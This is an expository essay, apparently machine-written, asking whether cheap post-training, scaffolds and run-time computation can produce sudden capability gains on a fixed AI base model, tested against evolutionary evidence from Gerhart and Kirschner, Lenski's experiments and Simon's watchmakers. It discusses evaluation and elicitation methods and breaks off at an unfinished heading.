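# Sudden AI capability gains on a fixed base model, and the evolutionary analogy behind them

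## The layers of an AI system and the argument to be tested

Large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, reach their users inside larger systems. Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text. They then train it further for particular uses and surround it with software that lets it search files, run programs and work through a task in many steps. The initial training is slow and very expensive. The later work is cheaper, and a developer can redo it many times on the same network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

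In evolution, the basic machinery of cells and embryos took billions of years to arise. Much of the later change came faster, by rearranging that machinery. If AI systems behave the same way, new software around an old network could produce sudden jumps in ability, and the network's own competence would limit the size of those jumps.

### One bug, layer by layer

Fixing a small bug shows what each layer contributes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the example of a login page that lets a visitor in when the password field is empty. Suppose the site's maintainer asks an AI system to fix it.

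The work began long before, with pretraining. Developers showed a network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text or code, and adjusted its weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The resulting network is the base model. It already contains most of the knowledge the repair will need: the grammar of the programming language, the usual structure of login code and the ways such code goes wrong. But a base model only continues text, so it may well respond to the maintainer's complaint with a second complaint, because one bug report often follows another on the web.

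Post-training is any training after pretraining, and it also changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and reward the good outputs. This suits programming because a computer can check the answer by running it. After post-training, the model treats the complaint as a request and proposes a correction, but it still has no access to the website's code. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, describes a model on its own as answering one prompt and then stopping, with no loop and no memory from one call to the next.

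The scaffold fills that gap. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a loop in which to act. Many 2026 papers call it a harness, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is software that runs an agent through test tasks and grades the results. A tool is a function outside the model that the scaffold carries out when the model outputs a request for it, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. Model and scaffold together make an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

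The cycle that drives an agent is the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the login bug it would run as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the maintainer's request.
2. The model generates either a final answer or a request for a tool, here a search for files that mention passwords.
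3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds its output to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool request in it.

After a few rounds, the agent has found the login file and added a check for an empty password. It runs the site's tests, one of which shows that a missing password still gets through, and corrects the check. Each round lengthens the prompt without changing the model's weights. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

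The maintainer can also use more computation at run time. The model might generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it proposes a correction, or the scaffold might collect ten candidate corrections, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. The weights stay fixed in both cases. The layers are not independent, though. Developers train recent models to reason at length, so post-training partly determines how much the extra computation helps.

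A scaffold can also assign several agents to the job. One looks for the fault, another writes the correction, and a third tries to log in without a password. The agents can be copies of one model with different instructions, or they can be different models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards scaffolds that choose which model acts at each step.

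### What the layers cost and how fast they change

A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Guo and colleagues report that training the largest version of Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours of chip time, or about 3,500 years on a single chip.

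Post-training has usually taken far less computation than pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques applied after pretraining and estimated that fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the original training computation, sometimes under 0.01%. The survey predates the current reasoning models, which need more computation in training. It also leaves out human labour, which is a large part of the cost. Even a small percentage can be a lot of computation, since 1% of the Llama figure is 35 years on one chip.

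Building a scaffold mainly takes programmers' time, and sometimes very little of it. Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found one complete scaffold in roughly 100 lines of Python with a single tool. Claude Code, near the other extreme, has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin marketplace. Extra computation at run time needs little development but adds to the cost of every task. Some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed added nothing to the cost of running a model, and others multiplied it by 100 or more. An increase that large can make a product with millions of users too expensive to run, but for someone who needs a dangerous task to succeed only once, the added cost is tiny compared with that of pretraining.

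Layers that take few resources to change can also be changed quickly. A new prompt needs only an edit and a redeployment. Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight scaffolds in April and July 2026. Between those dates, Codex gained configuration vocabulary copied word for word from part of Claude Code's, along with a feature for importing Claude Code sessions. By July, three of the study's April observations needed substantial revision. Scaffolds can change even faster than this. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a scaffold can change between two runs of a product, or within a single run if the agent edits its own tools.

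### Three meanings of "the same model"

When people report that "the same model" has improved, they may mean that the base model, the released weights or the whole system stayed the same. Each meaning leaves different layers free to change.

| What stays the same | What may change | Name of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Post-training, scaffold, tools, computation at run time | Fixed-base gain |
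| Released weights | Scaffold, tools, computation at run time | Fixed-model gain |
| Whole system | Only the task, and chance variation between runs | None |

A fixed-model gain is an improvement made without changing the weights, through scaffolds, tools or more computation at run time. A fixed-base gain is an improvement made without new pretraining, so it includes every fixed-model gain as well as gains from post-training. Suppose the maintainer's agent fails at first and later succeeds. If it succeeds because someone gave it a tool for running the tests, the gain is fixed-model. If it succeeds because the developer trained the model on security repairs, the gain is fixed-base but not fixed-model. Davidson and colleagues' term "post-training enhancements" covers prompts and scaffolds as well as further training, so it corresponds to fixed-base gains.

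Real cases are harder to classify. A scaffold may pass the hard step to a second, stronger model. The first model's weights have not changed, but it would be misleading to credit the improvement to better use of them, so it should not count as a fixed-model gain. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models with particular scaffolds, so a model may do badly in an unfamiliar scaffold for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Companies also disclose little about how they build their most advanced models, so outsiders comparing two releases may be unable to tell whether the two share a base model.

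### Benchmarks, elicitation and dangerous capabilities

A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problem reports from public Python projects, and a correction is accepted only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. A model cannot attempt such a task without a scaffold, so the score measures the two together. Gertler and colleagues want every benchmark report to identify both. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits the set-up.

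Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give, through prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, teams of agents and any tools that will maximise the score. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, says in its guidelines that the score should represent both what the model does when tested and what people could plausibly reach with some later enhancement.

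Elicitation matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among the subjects of such tests cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy that raises the risk of losing control of a system.

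Evaluators care about later gains because a developer may improve a model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it if they steal the weights, as METR (2024) warns in a companion study. A score below the danger threshold offers little reassurance unless evaluators can estimate how much such improvements could raise it.

### The argument in five premises

One more term is necessary. Base-level competence is how reliably a model performs the elementary steps that make up longer tasks. For the login bug, those steps include opening the right file, writing a valid edit and interpreting a test result correctly. The argument then runs:

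1. Evolution built its basic machinery slowly, and much later change came fast, by rearranging that machinery.
2. AI systems have a similar split, between a base that is costly and slow to replace and upper layers that are cheap and quick to change.
3. Changes to the upper layers can bring large gains while the base stays fixed.
4. The base limits those gains.
5. So a test in one scaffold can understate what the same model will later do, by an amount that its base-level competence bounds.

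The argument combines claims from several literatures, and no single author makes all of it. The claim about evolution comes from biology, particularly the work of John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner, who call the old, reused mechanisms conserved core processes. Davidson and colleagues supply much of the case that the base is expensive while additions can be cheap and powerful. They measure the additions by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to bring the same benefit. They also suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures that start below the level of capability that looks hazardous. The claim that the base sets a limit draws on research into scaffolds and reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the worry behind the conclusion, that post-training or scaffolding might improve radically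 and make openly released models more dangerous over time.

The argument depends least on its evolutionary premise. Its claims about AI could all be true even if the biology were wrong, and researchers can test them directly on AI systems. Biology offers a possible precedent for fast change on top of a conserved base, which is a reason to look for both large gains and a limit on them. The conclusion needs both, because if the upper layers bring large gains without a limit, today's test is nearly useless as a guide to next year, and if they add very little, one careful test is probably enough.

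The claim that the base model "limits" a system has to be about how well the system uses its tools, since the tools can supply what the model lacks. A web search brings in facts that pretraining never supplied, and a test suite catches errors that the model would have missed. But an agent that cannot pick out the right search result, or that breaks one thing for each thing it repairs, gets little from either tool. This competence stays fixed while the weights do, so evaluators could in principle measure it once. Post-training is harder for the argument because it can raise the competence itself. The base model then limits the system only if pretraining restricts what post-training can achieve, and evaluators need that to be true when anyone can download and retrain the model's weights.

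## Slow foundations and fast rearrangement in evolution

For most of its history, life on Earth consisted of single cells. Large animals with heads, guts and limbs become common in the fossil record only about 540 million years ago, at the start of the Cambrian period. Fish, insects, birds and mammals all evolved in roughly the last seventh of life's history. The argument's first premise is that this later change went faster because it reused old machinery.

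A layered burst is a fast round of change that recombines parts supplied by an earlier, slower layer. In biology, a case must meet three conditions to count as one. The parts must be older than the new trait and must have had other uses before it. The step that produces the trait must be small or quick compared with the history of the parts. The same step must also fail, or achieve much less, in an organism that lacks the parts. If it worked equally well without them, the old layer would not limit the new change. Fossils can rarely be used to test this last condition, so the experiments below are stronger evidence than the broad history of life.

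### Four episodes of basic innovation

Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, propose that most of the anatomy and physiology that animals have evolved since the Cambrian came from changes in regulation, meaning when, where and how much an animal uses components it already has. Other biologists had stressed regulation before them, for instance to explain how humans and chimpanzees can differ so much with such similar proteins. Gerhart and Kirschner add an account of the things under regulation, the conserved core processes, and of why these respond so well to small changes. They date the core processes to four episodes:

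| When | In which organisms | What first arose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion years ago | Early bacteria-like cells | Energy metabolism, copying of DNA, translation of genes into proteins, cell membranes |
| 2 billion years ago | Early complex cells | Internal skeleton, motor proteins, secretion, a controlled cell cycle, sexual reproduction |
| 1 billion years ago | Early multicellular animals | 15–20 signalling pathways between cells, cell adhesion, sheets of cells, specialised cells |
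| Shortly before the Cambrian | Animals with early body axes | Head-to-tail and back-to-belly patterning, division of the embryo into a map of compartments |

Most of this innovation consisted of new proteins. Animals then kept this toolkit almost unchanged. Gerhart and Kirschner support that claim with the mouse genome. Of the mouse's gene sequences, 23% have counterparts in bacteria and similar simple cells, another 29% in plants, fungi and single-celled relatives, and another 27% in animals outside the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. In total, 79% of mouse genes keep sequences from before the Cambrian. The number of genes has not grown much either. Most animals, from sea anemones to humans, have 20,000 to 25,000, compared with 6,400 in yeast and 4,600 in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Gerhart and Kirschner think animals manage with so few because they use the same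 components in many combinations.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts the mouse genes that resemble genes in distant relatives and doesn't measure how much of a mouse depends on the other 21%. In a genome of 20,000 to 25,000 genes, 21% is 4,200 to 5,250, or about as many as *E. coli* has. Gerhart and Kirschner themselves list new proteins that early vertebrates evolved after the Cambrian began, including proteins for bone, for hair and skin, and for the insulation around nerve fibres. They also list the adaptive immune system, which learns to recognise particular infections, and they call all these significant additions to the toolkit. Their theory mostly holds, but these exceptions are important.

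The dates in the table show roughly when each set of components first appeared, with gaps of about a billion years between the earlier ones, but not how long each set took to evolve once it had started. The foundations may have been slow in the sense that long periods passed without a new one, but each may still have evolved quickly.

### How a small change can have a large effect

A theory that gives regulation most of the work has an obvious difficulty. A new limb involves thousands of genes. If each gene needed its own mutation to switch it on at the right time and place, useful new traits would almost never appear. Gerhart and Kirschner's answer is that the core processes need very little instruction. They call the main reason weak linkage, which works as follows:

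1. A core process can produce a complex output by itself.
2. Under normal conditions it also inhibits itself, so nothing happens.
3. A signal interferes with the inhibition.
4. The full output follows, however simple the signal was.

The vertebrate nervous system begins this way. In the early embryo, a small group of cells known as the organizer causes nearby cells to develop into the central nervous system. Those cells can already form nervous tissue, but they secrete and receive a signal that blocks it. The organizer secretes a few proteins that disable this signal without binding to the cells themselves, and the nervous system starts to form. Biologists had assumed for decades that the organizer must send detailed instructions.

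The link is weak because the signal carries almost no information about the result. A mutation can therefore replace one signal with another without changing the response. Gerhart and Kirschner say this seems to have happened in sex determination. Temperature or crowding determines whether an embryo becomes male or female in some fish and reptiles, while a gene on a chromosome does so in other vertebrates. The underlying mechanism is similar in both groups.

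Exploratory processes reduce the number of mutations needed for a change in another way. They generate many outcomes, largely at random, and keep the few that meet a local need. Microtubules, the stiff fibres of the cell's internal skeleton, grow outward from a centre in random directions. Each one is unstable and soon shrinks back unless its tip meets a stabilising agent at the edge of the cell. As more fibres survive on one side, the cell takes on a definite shape. If the cell places the agent somewhere else, the same process produces a different shape. Nerves find their targets in a similar way. The embryo sends out too many nerve fibres, and those that reach a muscle receive a protein that keeps them alive, while the rest withdraw.

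When a forelimb evolves into a wing, the bones change in length and thickness, but the muscles, nerves and blood vessels need few matching mutations of their own. Muscle cells migrate into the growing limb and position themselves according to its bone and skin. Nerve fibres then grow out until they reach the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards any tissue that is short of oxygen.

Experiments on beaks have tested this idea directly. Darwin's finches share a common ancestor, but some species now have heavy beaks and others thin ones. Clifford Tabin's group found that embryos of a heavy-beaked species produce a signalling protein called Bmp earlier, and in larger amounts, than those of a thin-beaked one. The group then added Bmp to the developing face of a chicken embryo. The chick grew a deep, broad beak instead of the usual small pointed one, and the beak's parts fitted together and joined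 properly to the head. In a later experiment, raising the level of another evolutionarily old protein, calmodulin, made the beak longer. The levels of these two proteins therefore control much of a beak's overall form. The chick experiment shows that a simple change can produce a coordinated one, but not how many mutations the finches needed.

Gerhart and Kirschner conclude that the core processes define "the envelope of possibilities of what regulatory change can achieve". Extra Bmp deepens a beak because the cells that build beaks already respond to Bmp. It would do nothing in tissue that could not detect the protein. This part of their theory most resembles a ceiling, but it is also the hardest to test, because they offer no method for working out the envelope in advance. Anyone who infers the envelope from the animals that did evolve will always find that evolution stayed inside it.

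The envelope has also grown. Beaks develop from neural crest cells, which migrate through the vertebrate embryo and form teeth, antlers and much of the skull, depending on where they settle. Gerhart and Kirschner include these cells among the features that early vertebrates added after the Cambrian began. The beak, their best example of fast rearrangement, therefore depends partly on a foundation younger than the four in the table.

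### Simon's watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex things to contain old parts. His 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if a phone call interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

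Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, which has a chance of 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 43 in a million. Hora must complete 111 units per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each attempt at a unit succeeds about 90% of the time. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

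The exact figure is nearer 2,000. If *p* is the chance of interruption, a unit of *n* parts takes on average ((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/*p* steps to complete, counting the wasted ones. Simon's shortcut charged Hora about five parts for each attempt, which is what he loses in an interruption, whereas a finished unit takes ten. The correction does no harm to his point, but the same formula reveals how much depends on the interruptions:

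| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 times |

Stable units help greatly when work often goes wrong, though they are a slight hindrance if it never does. Mutation goes wrong very often, so evolution plausibly belongs in the top row.

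The story can be extended to illustrate a layered burst. Building the 100 small units takes up about 90% of Hora's work. If he had a stock of them and they suited a different watch, he could build it with only the last 11 assemblies. That would take about 116 steps instead of 1,174, making the new watch ten times as fast to build as the first.

Simon assumes that half-built units hold together. Mittenthal, Caetano-Anollés and Caetano-Anollés (2012), in *Biphasic patterns of diversification and the emergence of modules*, cite him for the idea that parts bind more tightly within a unit than between units, and they try to explain how such units could form. In evolution, a unit usually lasts only if it does something useful by itself, because otherwise mutations gradually destroy it.

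### A hard function built from easier ones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether complex functions need useful intermediates to evolve. They used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs could gain extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The reward rose with difficulty, from a doubling of speed for the easiest functions to a 32-fold increase for the hardest, EQU. This function checks, at each position, whether two strings match. Only one of the 26 available instructions performs logic, and EQU requires using it at least five times.

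EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the latter populations produced more variants on average (about 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). In another 360 populations, one or two of the easier functions earned nothing, and 124 of these populations still evolved EQU. Evolving EQU evidently required rewards for some of the easier functions, but not for any particular one.

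EQU always appeared abruptly. The first program that could perform it differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 populations and by two in the other four. Lenski and colleagues followed one lineage in detail. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions, and deleting any one of 35 of those instructions would have eliminated EQU. Of those 35, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of the 27 were in place before EQU worked. An observer who measured only EQU would have recorded zero for 110 steps and then complete success. The mutation just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

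The experiment fits the first premise less well in another respect. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one function that the parent could perform. The old parts were necessary, but most of the programs broke some of them to build EQU, whereas animals have conserved theirs.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that could evolve through easier, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such a path. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether complex features can evolve at all. But because of this choice, the result of zero in 50 applies to functions of this type, over runs of this length, and may not hold more generally.

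### Thirty-one thousand generations before citrate

An experiment on living bacteria meets all three conditions fairly well. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and kept them growing in flasks with a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use that inability to help define the species. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on the citrate despite the oxygen.

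The change might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that population. The laboratory had frozen samples throughout, so Zachary Blount could restart evolution from different points. He and his colleagues first published these replays in 2008. His 2011 dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones did produce some. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he ran three separate replays, and in all of them citrate users were more likely to arise from later generations, whereas a single rare mutation would have been equally likely at every point.

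Across the replays, 270 clones produced 17 citrate-using mutants. These came from only 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) then sequenced 29 clones and divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages.

The first is potentiation, in which the population acquired at least two mutations that made citrate use easier to evolve. In the replays, 8 of 37 clones from the branch that later evolved citrate use produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the two other branches that survived alongside it.

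The next step, actualization, created the ability. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters and put a second copy of the gene beside an existing promoter, or on-switch, that works in oxygen. The new ability was weak at first. The experiment moved cells to a fresh flask every day, but when the researchers built the same arrangement into a bacterium that did not yet use citrate, the cells took more than 60 hours to start growing after the glucose ran out. The arrangement gave them an advantage of only 1%.

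Further duplications refined the ability to use citrate by adding copies of the gene with its new switch. Soon after generation 33,000, the citrate users took over and the population grew several times larger. After tens of thousands of generations of preparation, they had gone from a barely detectable ability to dominance in about 2,000.

Blount and colleagues also tested whether the final step depended on the earlier ones. They put many copies of the new gene arrangement into the original ancestor and into a clone that already had the potentiating mutations. The clone grew strongly on citrate, but the ancestor grew poorly on it. The foundation for a new trait includes genes that did not change as the trait evolved, as well as the handful of potentiating mutations. Jagdish et al. (2020), in *Probing the deep genetic basis of a novel trait in Escherichia coli*, call the full set of genes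 that a trait requires its deep genetic basis.

The long wait for citrate use to evolve is harder to interpret. Even the prepared clones produced citrate users extremely rarely, so chance accounts for some of the delay. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that only one of the twelve populations had evolved the trait after 30 years. Other microbiologists have since selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and got equivalent rearrangements in far fewer generations. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks had glucose every day and little to gain from a weak ability to use anything else. How long a foundation takes to evolve depends on what the environment selects for as well as on how difficult the foundation is.

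### Populations that learn to rearrange

Gerhart and Kirschner regard the ease of rearrangement as a by-product. They think core processes became robust and adaptable because that helped individual animals survive changing conditions, and that later evolution happened to benefit. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon simulated one way this could happen.

In simulations of about 100,000 generations, they evolved circuits made of simple logic gates and RNA molecules that had to fold into a target shape. Some populations had a fixed goal. One circuit, for example, had to determine whether either of two pairs of inputs contained a mismatch. For other populations, the researchers changed the goal every 20 generations but always built it from the same kinds of subgoal, so a circuit might have to detect a match in a pair where it previously had to detect a mismatch.

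After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could switch to a familiar goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. The populations with fixed goals needed about twelve times as many generations and five times as many mutations when their goal changed. Parter and colleagues found that the first group adapted faster because a few positions in their genomes had become triggers. A mutation at a trigger flipped a whole module from one prepared state to another, which is a simple form of weak linkage.

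The tests with new goals are more informative about limits, because they show that evolving in changing environments helped to the extent that the new goals resembled the old ones. When a goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, both circuits and RNA from the changing environments adapted faster than their rivals. When one subgoal was entirely new, the circuits still won about 70% of direct competitions, but the RNA had no significant advantage. When the goal was a random function with no shared structure, the circuits lost their advantage too, and each side won equally often.

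This flexibility was also easy to lose. When Parter and colleagues gave well-prepared circuits a constant goal and a slight reward for using fewer gates, the circuits lost most of their flexibility within a few tens of generations. They had been larger than necessary, and the spare capacity soon disappeared once it was no longer useful. Gerhart and Kirschner's core processes have lasted for over half a billion years, which they explain by arguing that most mutations in these components are lethal. The simulated circuits had no such protection. The theory also predicts that easy rearrangement should go with more genetic variety in a population, but the flexible populations in the simulations had less.

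### The Cambrian explosion

The sudden appearance of animals in the Cambrian is the most famous candidate for a layered burst. About half of the modern animal phyla, the broadest groupings of animals by body plan, seem to have originated then, within about 20 million years. The last of Gerhart and Kirschner's four episodes came just before, so the burst may have happened because the toolkit was complete. There are several rival explanations, and some of them don't involve the toolkit.

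The burst may be partly an illusion, because animals could have diversified long before as soft-bodied creatures, leaving few fossils until they evolved shells and skeletons. Molecular clocks, which estimate the age of a common ancestor from differences in its descendants' DNA, have placed some of the splits between phyla around 800 million years ago. Koonin (2007), in *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution*, questions the reliability of such estimates. Soft-bodied animals should also have left burrows and tracks, but geologists find very few from before the last few million years of the preceding period.

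Rising oxygen may explain the timing of the Cambrian explosion. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, especially predators. The level in the sea rose before or during the Cambrian, though geologists disagree about when and by how much. More oxygen would have allowed bigger and faster animals without determining their forms. If the rise came tens of millions of years early, something else must have set off the explosion.

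The trigger could have been ecological. Once some animals began to hunt others, shells, spines, eyes and burrowing became more valuable, and each new defence favoured new means of attack. Such an arms race can speed up evolution without any change in the underlying genetics.

These explanations are compatible. Animals may have needed the toolkit, the oxygen and the predators together, and because the explosion happened only once, we can't test each factor separately. The dates are a problem for the first premise whichever side of the dispute is right. All animals with left and right sides share the toolkit, so it must be older than their common ancestor. If the molecular clocks are right, the toolkit was complete some 250 million years before the explosion and cannot have set it off. If the fossils are right, the last foundation came so soon before the burst that it is difficult to call one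 slow and the other fast. The Cambrian is consistent with a layered burst, but the bacteria in Lenski's flasks are much better evidence for one.

### Bursts in the foundations

Koonin's own model conflicts with the order of slow foundations followed by fast rearrangement. He argues that the major transitions in the history of life begin with a very fast phase, in which genetic elements mix and recombine freely. Once a stable, efficient combination emerges, the mixing dies down and evolution continues more slowly along separate branches. He applies this to the first complex molecules, to viruses, to bacteria and to the complex cells from which animals descend. In the last case, one cell permanently took in another, and an influx of genes from the inner cell reorganised the host.

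In Koonin's model, a burst produces the foundations and slow evolution follows. This only partly conflicts with Gerhart and Kirschner, because Koonin's fast phases also recombine existing material, whether short protein fragments, genes, or whole cells that had evolved separately for a long time. Each burst therefore builds on an older layer, but the model has no single long period of construction followed by a single fast period of use. Koonin leaves open whether the model covers the animal phyla, and suggests that a rewiring of gene regulation might have played the role of mixing there. The model is a hypothesis, and Koonin says that a firm reconstruction of the order in which the deepest branches of life separated would count heavily against it.

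A survey of proteins also suggests that the layers alternate. Mittenthal and colleagues describe estimates of when each known family of protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, first appeared. The rate at which new families appeared rose, fell to a low point, and then rose to a second peak as the main divisions of life separated and cells began to combine domains in many new ways. It then declined again, perhaps because existing domains already filled most of the available roles. The dates depend on family trees reconstructed from living organisms and on a molecular clock that may not run evenly for every family. If they are even roughly right, new domain families kept appearing after large-scale recombination began, and for a time both increased together.

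### A limit on what comes quickly

The three claims in the first premise are not equally well supported. It is very well established that new traits depend on old parts. The evidence includes the mouse genome, the chick's beak, the programs that never evolved EQU, and the bacteria that grew poorly on citrate without the right ancestry. Rearrangement is faster than construction in the cases where someone has measured both, but the size of the difference varies with the environment, and no common scale exists for comparing a billion years of cell evolution with 2,000 generations in a flask. The old layer is also a poor predictor of when a burst will come. Horseshoe crabs have the same basic toolkit as every other animal with a left and a right side, but their form has changed little in hundreds of millions of years.

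The claim of a ceiling needs the most qualification. A firm ceiling would require a base that stays the same while everything above it changes, and nothing in biology holds the base fixed. Mutations occur in core genes as well as regulatory ones, and although most changes to core genes are fatal, a few gave early vertebrates bone and a new immune system. Lenski's bacteria could not use citrate at generation 10,000, but the same lineage could at generation 33,000. In both cases, the base limited what a population could reach in a few steps, and over a longer time the base itself changed.

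## Whether the biological pattern carries over to AI

AI researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the evolutionary record. Several roboticists and neuroscientists conclude that AI needs perception and movement before it can reason as people do, because these abilities took hundreds of millions of years to evolve in animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, concludes from the few million years between apes and humans that a small addition to the right base can bring enormous ability very quickly.

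Both arguments rest on the assumption that traits that evolved late did so quickly because an older layer was already in place. They concern the second premise, that AI systems also have a base that is slow and expensive to build and upper layers that are quick and cheap to add. The difference in cost is well documented. It is less clear whether the layers of an AI system depend on one another as an animal's do, or have to develop in the same order.

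### Perception and movement first

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined our senses and movements for about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In his view, abstract thought only seems difficult because we are still bad at it.

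Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this into a research programme in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He dated the first cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. On those dates, humans have existed for the last 0.07% of the history of life. Brooks inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and respond to its surroundings. He built his robots in the same order, starting each with one complete layer of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and testing it in real rooms before adding another.

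Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers made a similar case in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They wanted researchers to focus less on language and games and more on the abilities that all animals have inherited from 500 million years of evolution.

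The common argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, and very little time to add abstract reasoning.
2. The time each ability took indicates how difficult it was to produce.
3. Reasoning came quickly because it drew on the older abilities.
4. So AI developers should build perception and movement first, and reasoning will then take relatively little extra work.

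Step 2 is doubtful. Most of Brooks's 3.5 billion years passed before there were any animals, so that figure is little evidence of how hard it is to see or walk. The time a trait takes to evolve also depends on how useful it is in its environment, as with Lenski's bacteria. Abstract reasoning may have come late because it is hard, because it had to build on earlier abilities, or because it gave few earlier animals an advantage.

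Later developments in AI provide a practical test of step 4. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three months later, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household robot that staff could operate remotely for chores it had not learned. AI therefore reached a level of mathematics beyond almost all adults before robots could be relied on for housework. This is consistent with Moravec's claim that reasoning is easier than movement, but it contradicts the claim that AI must master movement first.

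Some robot developers have reversed the order. For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it further to control a robot arm. In new situations, the robot succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor without that background. The web material helped it recognise objects and interpret instructions, but RT-2 learned no new movements from it and could only recombine the physical skills in its robot training data. The layers could therefore be added in a different order, but each still limited what the combination could do.

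Brooks's side can reasonably argue that language models got their base from people with bodies, who wrote the text and filled it with what they know about falling cups and locked doors. This may well be why the models can reason about everyday situations at all. But anyone who argues this also concedes that an AI system can get that knowledge from text, without first acquiring it through its own senses and limbs.

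### From apes to humans
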